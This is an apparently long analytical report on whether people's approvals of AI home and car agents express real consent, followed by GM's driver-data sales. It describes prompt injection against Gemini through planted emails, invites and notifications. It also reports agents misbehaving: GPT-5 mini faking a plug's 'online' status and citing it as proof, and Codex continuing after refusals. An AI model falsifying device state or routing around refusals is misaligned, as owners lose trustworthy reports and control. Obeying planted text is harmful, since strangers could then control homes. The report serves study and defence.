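If a prompt doesn't explain what an action will do, a person may be unable to make an informed choice even the first time they are asked. Most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ask about one command or call at a time, and some offer only "allow" or "deny". In a home, the equivalent would be "Run script.goodnight?", for a script that locks the doors, lowers the heating and switches off the hall camera. A person could read that prompt carefully and still not know that the camera will be switched off.

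A person lacks a real alternative when refusing would leave them much worse off or change nothing. If the woman who can't reach her front door gets an unclear request to unlock it, refusing leaves her carer outside. Refusing also doesn't always stop an agent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals.

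Asking for approval less often should help with habituation and overload, but not with prompts that nobody can understand or that nobody can realistically refuse.

### Phones, browsers and cookie banners

Researchers studied this question with phone apps before there were AI agents to approve. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, users had to accept all of an app's permissions or not install it.

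Users did have preferences that their approvals didn't show. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones and then asked the owners about particular cases. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

People become habituated to warnings early. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports that brain scans showed a sharp drop in visual activity the second time people saw a security warning. But people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of encryption warnings, while Firefox users, who saw a different design, clicked through 33%. Both groups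 clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings.

Cookie banners show how much the available answers affect consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested banner designs on 40 people and found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. It is unlikely that this change made people want more tracking. Fatigue also affects what people do. In *The Role of Privacy Fatigue in Online Privacy Behavior*, Choi, Park and Jung (2018) surveyed 324 internet users and reported that weariness with managing their own data influenced their behavior more strongly than concern about privacy did. Someone can care about the privacy risks of a hallway camera and still be too tired of managing data to open its settings.

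### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%.

Careful users would also have a high approval rate if nearly every request were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, has an even higher one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it in OpenAI's own work. In the paper's illustration, 10,000 actions produce 720 requests, and the reviewer refuses seven.

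A better measure of choice is how much more often people approve actions they want than actions they don't want. Someone who approves both at the same rate isn't expressing a choice, whether that rate is 50% or 97%.

Anthropic's experiment measured how often people approve unwanted actions. Its paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts, which fits what critics say about fatigue. A home agent that asked about everything could easily produce 50 prompts in a day, although a household would see them spread over the day rather than in one sitting.

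But the testers were already missing about five dangerous commands in six near the start, when the session had hardly had time to tire them. They may have brought old habits with them or struggled to interpret the commands. They may also not have cared much, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Whatever the reason, asking less often would have fixed only a small part of the problem. (Anthropic also had its automated reviewer to promote.)

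Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan sets out the work as a whole and rejecting one can simply mean asking for a better one. Still, the 39% rate shows that users haven't stopped reading the plans.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed any command beginning with "python", which is nearly as broad. Of the 16 people who tested ConLeash, 13 told Li and colleagues during screening that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read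 prompts carefully.

Turning prompts off can be a considered decision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. Experienced users may have learned what the agent does well, or they may be tired of clicking. Their approvals look identical in the log, which is why Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

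### Yan's experiment

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary household life. The 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of handling email, then a trip to the airport, then tidying up the travel plans. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks, and seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for. Each action came with a plain-language description that gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

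Yan compared three designs. In one, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In another, an automated reviewer let eight actions through and asked the 44 participants about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, 35 people first set a standing rule (go ahead, ask first or never do it) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the day's actions fitted none of the four kinds and ran automatically.

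Participants who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those with the reviewer. The gap with the reviewer was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time, because participants also had to set them. The average total time was 129 seconds with rules and 142 seconds with approval of every action.

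Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. As a result, they were prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group, and they approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

The table shows how often people approved each kind of overreach when a prompt appeared.

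| What the agent proposed | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules, set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
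| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

This result is uncomfortable for people who favour rules. They expect users to make calm decisions in advance, but most of these users put the decision off. For private information, "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach without disrupting the day's tasks, none of which required private data, but only ten of the 35 users chose it. They couldn't have known that beforehand, though, and "never" rules elsewhere did block 11 actions that the tasks needed.

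The results also give little support to people who favour prompts. The agent had asked in plain words about almost everything that went wrong, and a person had agreed. Even people who had to approve every action let 40% of the overreach through.

People who saw fewer prompts did not judge them better, so fatigue doesn't explain the pattern either. Those with the reviewer saw ten prompts instead of 18 but approved slightly more of the overreach. Those with rules saw about 11 and approved far more. However, an 11-minute session is probably too short for much fatigue to build up, so Yan's result doesn't rule out fatigue over a winter.

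The approval rate under rules was high partly because participants who had chosen "never" were not asked, which left the more willing ones to answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even after counting everything that "never" blocked, 60% of all overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve each action. Perhaps people who have set rules feel they have already dealt with the matter and treat later prompts as a formality, though Yan's data can't confirm this. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor indicator of how much they had blocked.

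Whether these approvals were real choices depends on what overreach means. Yan defined it as going beyond the assigned task, not as going against the person's wishes, and someone who accepts an offer of travel insurance for $12 may simply want it. Participants also told the actions apart, since those asked to approve each action allowed 94% of the needed ones and 40% of the overreach, a gap of 54 points. If Anthropic's testers approved ordinary prompts as often as its real users do, their gap was only about 11 points. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one difference is that Yan's participants read sentences such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers read computer commands.

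Participants' earlier answers make the approvals look less reliable. Before the simulated day began, participants said what they would want an assistant to do in similar cases. People in the rules group who had answered "never" were later prompted about a matching action 56 times, and they approved it 24 times. Some may have had good reasons, since a $25 lounge pass is easier to judge than an unnamed "optional add-on". But nearly half the group reversed a "never" at least once within a few minutes, although the agent only asked for approval and didn't try to persuade them.

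Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, which could have distorted the comparison. The result was similar in the original sample, which had only 16 people with rules. They blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved each action.

### When agents damaged files

Yan's participants had nothing to lose, unlike many of the people in the reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws that would let them do so. It excludes cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports that made clear whether the files could be recovered, 40% described a permanent loss, total or partial.

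Failures in human review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the user saw a prompt that didn't show what would happen. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains, which even an alert user can't learn from the prompt.

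These numbers don't show that turning prompts off is dangerous. The 80 cases make up 28% of the reports, and Anthropic found that 25% of Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. The two figures cover different products and periods, but they don't suggest that people without prompts run into trouble much more often. People also report disasters and not uneventful sessions, so the collection can't show how often things go wrong. The reports do show that the user is rarely the only one at fault. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around it contributed to 218.

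Zhong and colleagues propose changing when the agent asks for approval. Their file system holds the agent's changes in a staging area, so the user sees the actual effects before deciding whether to keep them. The system asks in advance only about actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password file. In 112 routine tasks, this approach needed less of the user's attention, and the agents succeeded as often as before. A home could similarly stage a new heating schedule and show the owner the whole week before it took effect, but it couldn't stage opening a door, because that has an immediate physical effect.

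### Supervisors who lose practice

A more capable agent might also make its user's approvals less informed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents have the same effect, and add that users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent's work on it at the same time. Their position paper draws on evidence from many fields, much of it about professional skills, which most people don't need to run a thermostat. Home users could instead lose their knowledge of how their own house normally runs. Without it, a prompt that proposes 14 °C in the spare room looks as reasonable as one that proposes 17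 °C.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of supervision in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes did the work correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that passed every available check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, and some misread the evidence of a defect. Silent failures are also common in homes, where a camera that an agent has switched off looks the same as one that is recording.

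In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, 12 other people gave a more sympathetic account of inattention. They said they checked carefully when the stakes were high and let small things go, often on purpose. That is sensible for lamps, but it goes wrong when a request to share a camera clip appears in the same box with the same two buttons. One interviewee also admitted that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

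People can protect themselves without understanding much. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. They avoided more of the manipulation, largely because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Often they hadn't noticed the manipulation. Supervising the agent also narrowed their attention, took more mental effort and weakened their sense of control. So a refusal may be no better informed than an approval, but a mistaken refusal usually does less harm.

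Asking people for more approvals can make them less safe if their attention runs out. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person to review five actions a day with one that asks for 500. Each request uses up some attention and makes a careless approval more likely the next time, so beyond a certain point the extra requests let through more dangerous actions than they catch. Turan calculated this using a model of a reviewer who tires, not data from real reviewers, so the result doesn't show whether a household's limit is closer to six prompts a day or 60.

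### A field experiment in homes

None of the experiments involved a lock, a boiler or a car, and none of the participants stood to lose anything of their own. People at home could therefore be more careful than the participants were, or less. They may take far more care over their own front door than over an imaginary timesheet, and "unlock" is easier to understand than a line of code. But participants in a paid study are sitting down and looking at the screen, while prompts at home arrive when people are busy with something else, such as cooking, and keep arriving for months.

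An experiment to settle the question might recruit 500 households that already use an agent, assign them at random to five groups, and run for 12 weeks. Two groups would get a prompt for every change the agent makes, and two only for changes that can't be undone. Within each pair, one group would see only the command, and the other would see a plain sentence giving the effect and the reason. This would separate the effect of the number of prompts from the effect of their wording, which existing studies don't do. The fifth group would set rules with ranges and time limits, and would see a prompt only when a rule required one.

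Before the study began, the adults would mark on a list of possible actions which ones they would want and in what circumstances. About every two weeks, the agent would request something they had ruled out, such as sending hall-camera clips to a repair firm. If someone approved it, the platform would block the action and immediately tell them it had been a test. Households would have to agree to these tests beforehand, which would make them a little warier than normal, but this effect would be the same in all five groups.

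The researchers would compare how often people approved these requests with how often they approved ones they had said they wanted, and check whether the gap shrank between the first week and the last. Six tests per household would give 600 tests in each group, enough by a rough calculation to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. The next morning, the researchers would show people a few requests they had really approved and ask whether they would approve them again. The answers would help separate people who had changed their minds for good reasons from people who hadn't been reading.

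If the gap stayed wide after 12 weeks among households that saw a few clearly worded prompts a day, critics would have to accept that approvals can express a choice. If the gap closed even in those households, supporters of prompts would have little basis for saying that approvals do so. If wording made a large difference but the number of prompts didn't, companies that answer complaints about consent fatigue by asking less often would do better to reword their prompts.

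A version for cars could give drivers the same request when they are parked and when they are moving. "Send last month's trips to your insurer?" would be suitable, because the platform can block the transfer and approving it doesn't affect how the car drives. Requests about the route or the doors would have to be tested in a simulator, because a request that startles a driver at 110 km/h could endanger people who never agreed to take part.

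## Do limits hold when the agent is deceived or mistaken?

A household can read every prompt, write sensible rules and still lose control of its devices. A stranger can plant text in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may follow it as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent can also make a mistake on its own, or the company behind a device can leave its servers insecure, so that a stranger reaches a camera without going through the agent. Someone who agreed to use an agent hasn't agreed to any of this, and a defence against one of these failures may not prevent the others.

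### Planted text and Google's Gemini

In August 2025, at the Black Hat security conference, researchers showed Google's Gemini assistant controlling devices in an apartment on an outsider's instructions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 scenarios in which an attacker planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations or shared documents. The user only had to ask Gemini an ordinary question about their messages or appointments. Gemini then turned off the lights, opened the window shutters or switched on the boiler. In other scenarios it deleted appointments, gave away the user's location or started a video stream of the user.

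The user had connected the boiler to Gemini, which gave Gemini permission to operate it. A service that checked Gemini's access token would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The attacks harmed nobody, since the researchers ran them only on their own accounts. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, based on estimated impact and likelihood rather than a count of attacks. They scored switching on a boiler as a moderate safety problem and opening a window as a severe one, because a burglar might climb in.

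Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to address it. In June, Google said it had added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's own product. Nassi and colleagues thought defences of this sort would reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quoted a Google security director, Andy Wen, who called real cases "exceedingly rare" but expected the problem to last for a while. The article gives no figures to support either judgement.

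Yair's employer, the security company SafeBreach, published follow-up research in June 2026. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reported that notifications from messaging apps could change what Gemini said aloud, impersonate the user's contacts, set off connected tools and alter Gemini's long-term memory. A person's "yes" could also count as approval of a request they had not heard or understood, which was the worst finding for anyone who relies on confirmation prompts. *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (Expert Insights, 2026) describes the assistant's own safeguards as authorising actions that the user "never knowingly approved".

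SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google in August 2025, and Google fixed it that November, according to OffSeq's threat summary *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. The fix was a better classifier. Jungco reported that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

SafeBreach reported this second problem in the same month that the researchers presented the first, for which Google had just added more confirmations. Even an attentive user would have been answering the wrong question, so habitual approval wasn't to blame. Tying each approval to the exact inputs of a tool call wouldn't be enough unless the person also saw or heard those inputs through a channel that planted text can't influence. If the agent reads the request aloud, anything that can alter its speech can alter the request the person hears. A lock maker's app could instead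 show "Unlock front door now?" in fixed wording and collect the answer itself, much as a European bank must show a payer the amount and the payee.

### How often agents make mistakes on their own

No one has published an error rate for agents in real homes, so the evidence comes from simulated ones. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an early test, has more than 170,000 instructions for 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. The instructions involve one or more devices, and some are invalid because they refer to a device or function that the home doesn't have. Others mix valid and invalid requests. For example, someone might ask the agent to dim the bedroom lamp, start the vacuum and close the study curtains in a home where the study has no curtains. The agent should do the first two and report an error for the third.

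The mixed instructions were the hardest. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 13 models, got 38% of them entirely right, and only after seeing four worked examples. GPT-4o got 23% entirely right.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, October 2026) reports results for six models on 250 randomly chosen mixed instructions. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also wrote a small test of how models respond when something in the home breaks, and scored the models on 25 cases. The test covers power cuts, sensors that disagree, failed automations and threats to life. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's commands that were correct with the share of the required commands that it gave.

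| Model | Mixed instructions, answered in one go | Mixed instructions, working step by step | Failures in the home, working step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 86% | 88% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 85% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86% | 85% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 78% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46% | 45% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 28% | 38% |

The best F1 score on mixed instructions was 90%, for Grok with automatically improved prompts. This isn't comparable to the 38%, because F1 gives partial credit and the 38% doesn't. The older o3-mini had an F1 score of 86% on the full set of mixed instructions. These instructions involve about six devices on average. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of six parts right 86% of the time will get all six right only about 40% of the time. A mistake may affect only a lamp, or it may affect a more dangerous device such as an oven.

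No model scored above 49% with any method on the 25 cases of failures in the home. That is too few cases for the differences between models to mean much, and a sensible repair may lose points if it differs from the expected one. The low scores are still a concern, because a household needs the agent most when something has broken.

Most of those six models were already old by October. *SynthDCB* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, many of them from 2026, on 2,560 simulated home, car and phone tasks. A task counted as completed only if the model got all of it right. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 88.8% of tasks overall, 86.5% of those in homes and 87.0% of those in cars. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 82.0% overall. The tests are too different to compare scores directly, but whole-task scores in the eighties suggest that agents have improved a great deal since HomeBench.

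Some of the remaining failures are also trivial. Zhu and colleagues asked Astra to list devices that met some condition, and in 129 of its 132 failed attempts, it gave the correct list but added an answer nobody had asked for. Astra also correctly handled 89% of the requests that the home, car or phone couldn't fulfil. When instructions left out details, as in "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer," its success rate was 36 percentage points lower than with fully specified instructions. Part of that drop comes from the grading, which expected one exact result even though several brightness levels would satisfy most people. But people do talk to their homes this way, and a wrong guess about heating can cause more trouble than one about lighting.

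Agents are also weaker at writing automations than at carrying out direct commands. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 household tasks. In tasks that change the home, an agent fails if it alters a device the user didn't mention. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, completed 85% of tasks overall when it worked step by step, but only 64% of those that asked it to schedule an automation. An error in an automation can recur every night, so an owner who has the agent draft the house rules should at least read the conditions before saving them.

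A success rate can also obscure how agents fail. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, November 2026) put nine models in charge of a simulated house, run by real Home Assistant software, before, during and after a power cut. Across 810 runs, the best two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, repaired 96% and 94% of the faults with the original instructions. But gpt-oss-20b, preparing for an outage four hours away, switched off a fridge that the system had labelled critical. GPT-5 mini couldn't reconnect the television's plug, so it changed the plug's recorded status to "online" and then cited that status as proof that the plug was working.

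The fake status is the more worrying of the two, even though a television plug hardly matters. Someone who opens the fridge will notice that it's off, but nobody would notice a dead security camera that appeared as "online", and any automation that depended on it would use the false reading.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also found that improving an agent's instructions can make it worse at something its owner cares about. They used software to rewrite the agents' instructions automatically. Afterwards, Qwen3.8 27B kept more charge in the electric car, which the household might need to evacuate. But the share of critical demand it met during the outage fell from 84% to 62%, and the researchers counted machines that help people breathe at night as critical devices. An owner who approved the new instructions because they promised better battery management would not have known that the agent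 would meet less of the critical demand.

Everyday commands are easier than most of these tests, so a home agent should do better than 89%, but it would need to do much better. An agent that takes 51 actions a day and gets 99% of them right still makes a mistake about every other day. Most of those mistakes would involve a lamp or a degree of heating, which somebody in the room can correct, but a few would involve an oven or a freezer and could endanger the household.

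### When the maker lets strangers in

Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller when he found that the vacuum's credentials also gave him access to other people's vacuums. The AI Incident Database's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reports that he could reach live camera feeds, microphones and floor maps from nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DJI issued a fix, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), although TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported early on that some of the problem remained.

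The other owners had done nothing wrong. They had agreed to let a vacuum map their homes and send the maps to DJI, and they could not have learned from any setting in their app that a stranger could watch.

Shark vacuums had a similar flaw, and their maker was slower to deal with it. A researcher reported it in March 2026, and it was still unpatched when *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) described it on 17 July. The flaw exposed camera feeds, Wi-Fi credentials and stored maps of homes. It affected millions of devices, according to *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026). The Wi-Fi credentials may be the most serious part, because someone nearby can use them to join the home network, which may also include the lamps and locks.

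A flaw in a carmaker's systems can let a stranger control a car. In June 2024, Sam Curry and three other security researchers found that they could take over the remote functions of millions of Kia cars if they knew the number plate. They could locate, unlock and start a car without the owner being notified. Kia fixed the flaw that August, before the researchers published their findings, and said nobody had used it maliciously. Owners who had never used Kia's app, let alone an AI agent, were also exposed, because their cars had the hardware for the remote functions.

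None of these reports identifies a victim of a malicious attack, though an honest stranger did have access to Romo owners' homes. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that attackers had got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers of Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, between January 2019 and March 2020. In at least 910 accounts the intruders went further, for example by watching live video, and some used the cameras' speakers to threaten or insult the people inside, including children. The Commission blamed Ring for being slow to add ordinary protections against stolen passwords, and the company agreed to pay $5.8 million.

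The clearest evidence of harm to real people comes from insecure accounts and involves no AI agent. The attacks on Gemini remain demonstrations, as far as anyone has shown. That could change quickly, since far fewer homes had agents in 2025 than had doorbell cameras in 2019. For now, a reused camera password is a greater concern for a household than planted text.

### Matching defences to failures

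| Defence | Planted text | The agent's own mistake | A flaw in the maker's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | Works if the person sees the real request | Works if the person knows what the agent has missed | No help, because the intruder never triggers a prompt |
| Fixed rule | Limits the damage to what the rule allows | Same, unless the agent can alter the facts that the rule checks | Helps only if the device itself enforces the rule |
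| Hard limit on an action | Stops that action and no other | Stops that action and no other | Little help if the intruder bypasses the service that sets the limit |
| Separating untrusted text from commands | Addresses the cause | No help | No help |
| Local control | Little help, because the agent still reads messages | Depends on the model | Removes the remote route if the device doesn't need the maker's servers |

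Fixed rules work well here because they apply whatever the reason for the agent's request. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent a short list of tools and a temporary token that the owner could cancel, then told it to fetch information from restricted parts of Home Assistant. The agent tried the tools it had and failed. This was an informal trial in a home without critical devices, but the result isn't surprising, because none of the agent's tools could reach those areas.

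However, a rule can fail if the information it checks is false. For example, a rule might let the main water valve close only when a leak sensor reads "wet". An agent that can write the sensor's status, as GPT-5 mini did with the television plug, could set it to "wet" and then close the valve without breaking the rule. Agents should therefore not be able to write to the channels that devices use to report their state. Few owners will know that these channels exist, so the platform should block this access by default.

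Hard limits work equally well against deception and error, but they cover only the actions someone thought to list. Google's block on unlocking doors would stop an agent from opening the front door in response to text planted by a burglar. It would not stop the agent from opening a ground-floor window, which Nassi and colleagues treated as a way in for burglars. A limit on opening any part of the house to the outside would cover doors, windows, garages and pet flaps, including any the owner installs later.

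Separating untrusted text from commands addresses the root cause of prompt injection, but it is difficult because the agent still needs information from untrusted text, such as a plumber's message. Zhou and Zhang's rule that such information never extends an agent's permissions would help if software outside the model enforced it.

In a home, the untrusted material also includes sound and pictures. A character in a film may say "turn off the alarm", or a visitor may give a command as a joke. *PromptShield Home* (2026) describes an early defence that tries to distinguish such sounds and images from real commands. Its pilot scenarios also include remarks addressed to someone else and false signs of a medical emergency. The project's most useful result so far is that a system that never does anything scores 82%, because most situations in a home call for no action. A fair comparison of products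 therefore needs two figures rather than one overall score: how often the system obeys something it shouldn't, and how often it ignores its owner.

Local control is the only defence in the table that deals with a Romo-style flaw at its source, since a vacuum that never contacts DJI's servers can't leak through them. Running the model at home as well makes it somewhat less accurate. Most of the smallest models that Zhu and colleagues tested, which might fit on a phone or a cheap hub, completed fewer than 9% of the tasks. Qwen3.5 27B, which needs a good graphics card, completed 55%. The test gave local models much less room to respond than cloud models, which probably lowered their scores, and the smallest ones often failed because they couldn't follow the test's procedure. In a home, such a failure would usually mean that nothing happens. Qwen3.8 27B did far better in the power-cut experiment,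 needs only about 14 GB of memory, and would keep working on battery power without an internet connection.

Confirmation is the best protection against mistakes the agent makes because it lacks a fact that the person has. It works poorly against planted text unless the prompt comes from outside the agent, and Google's experience suggests that adding more prompts inside the assistant gives an attacker more prompts to imitate. For an owner with time for only one precaution, the best choice is to remove the tools the agent doesn't use. This helps against both deception and error, and it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment.

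### What incident data would have to include

Public databases can't yet show how common these problems are. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports about AI, classes the 2025 Gemini demonstration as an incident rather than a hazard. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* explains that the harm was "realized or at least demonstrated". By that standard, an experiment in the researchers' own apartment counts the same as an attack on a stranger's home, so a rising total could reflect more victims, more research or more news coverage.

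A useful count would separate attacks from demonstrations and record the cause of each case. It would also include the number of homes with agents and the number of actions those agents took. Ten burst pipes would be alarming among 5,000 homes but barely noticeable among 50 million. Google could use such numbers to support its claim that attacks are "exceedingly rare." If it followed 300,000 homes for a year, could detect every attack and found none, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one home in 100,000 is attacked each year.

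Detecting every attack is difficult. When planted text makes an agent turn off the heating, the platform's log shows an ordinary command from an authorised agent, exactly as it would for a mistake or something the owner wanted. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the text the agent read beforehand, the check that let the action through, the exact words of any prompt and a reading from the device afterwards. But a log of every message the agent reads would itself be a tempting target. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the log in the home for a month and share the relevant part only when the owner reports a problem.

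The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will fill some of the gap. But it covers a vulnerability only if there is evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited it, so a flaw that an honest owner discovers, as Azdoufal did, would not trigger the duty. Nor would an agent's mistake in switching off a freezer, because that isn't a security incident. The reports go to the authorities, who don't have to publish them case by case, so a household choosing a lock in 2027 may still have to rely on news stories.

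## Does consent limit what companies do with the data?

DJI unintentionally let a stranger watch its customers through their vacuums, but companies also share data deliberately. When customers complain, the companies often reply that the customers agreed. Disputes over cars are a good test of that reply because investigators have looked closely at what drivers saw, what they clicked and who received their data. If consent limits companies, they should at least have done only what the consent screen described.

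### How General Motors enrolled drivers

The most detailed case concerns General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar, which runs the connected services in GM's cars. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced its allegations in January 2025 and finalized a settlement a year later. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them, but the FTC's *Complaint* cites GM's contracts, internal privacy assessments and instructions to dealers.

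GM tried to enrol customers while they were still at the dealership where they had just bought or leased the car. They went through three screens:

1. The opening screen showed the OnStar terms and GM's privacy statement. Anyone who tried to decline got a warning that this would deactivate all services, including automatic crash response.
2. The next screen offered Smart Driver, a feature that gave drivers feedback and badges for their driving, together with alerts about such things as low tyre pressure. One "I Accept" button and one "I Decline" button covered both.
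3. The last screen summarised what the customer had chosen. It listed the notifications but left out Smart Driver.

Drivers who wanted flat-tyre alerts had to let GM monitor their driving through Smart Driver, and they wouldn't have learned this from the summary they could take home. GM's script for dealers described Smart Driver as one of several notifications that help maintain the car.

Reading the terms wouldn't have helped customers much. GM said in its privacy statement of May 2018 that it might share data for marketing "with necessary consents", or with insurers that the customer had authorised. A careful reader would have expected GM to ask again before sharing any data with an insurer.

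State investigators later alleged that dealership staff earned bonuses for enrolling customers and that GM ranked dealerships by enrolments, Smalley (2026) reported in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*. In many cases employees accepted the terms on the customer's behalf, according to the states' complaint as summarised by Richards (2026) in *GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data*. GM also told more than 370,000 drivers that they weren't in Smart Driver while it was collecting their data. Smalley reported that GM later unenrolled them without mentioning the mistake and allegedly let the brokers and insurers keep the data it had already passed on.

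### What the cars sent and who bought it

GM collected the data with two programs, which the FTC calls Task A and Task B.

| | Task A: location | Task B: driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | About nine million with recent OnStar equipment | Those enrolled in Smart Driver |
| When it recorded | Every three seconds from ignition | When the driver braked or accelerated hard or went over 80 mph, plus seat-belt use |
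| What it recorded | Position, direction, speed, time and, from 2019, an identifier for the car | The event, time, position and vehicle identification number (VIN) |
| Buyers | Wejo, a British car-data company, and later Jacobs Engineering | Verisk, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, Wejo and Jacobs |
| Main uses | Transport planning, outdoor advertising, choosing sites for shops | Reports on individual drivers for insurers |

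A person who drives for an hour a day produces about 440,000 location records a year if the car records its position every three seconds. GM's contracts called for coordinates with a resolution of 11 centimetres. Satellite positioning in an ordinary car is usually accurate only to a few metres, so the coordinates were more precise than they were accurate, but they were still good enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital's parking garage.

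GM first ran Task A on a limited number of cars for its own purposes. By 2018 its internal assessments listed "data monetization" as the main purpose, and it eventually expanded the program from around 500,000 cars to nine million because a contract with a buyer required it. Drivers had no part in that decision, and their terms stayed vague enough to allow it. At one point the data included the radio station playing in the car. GM approved each company to which Wejo and Jacobs passed the data, but it didn't name these companies to the drivers.

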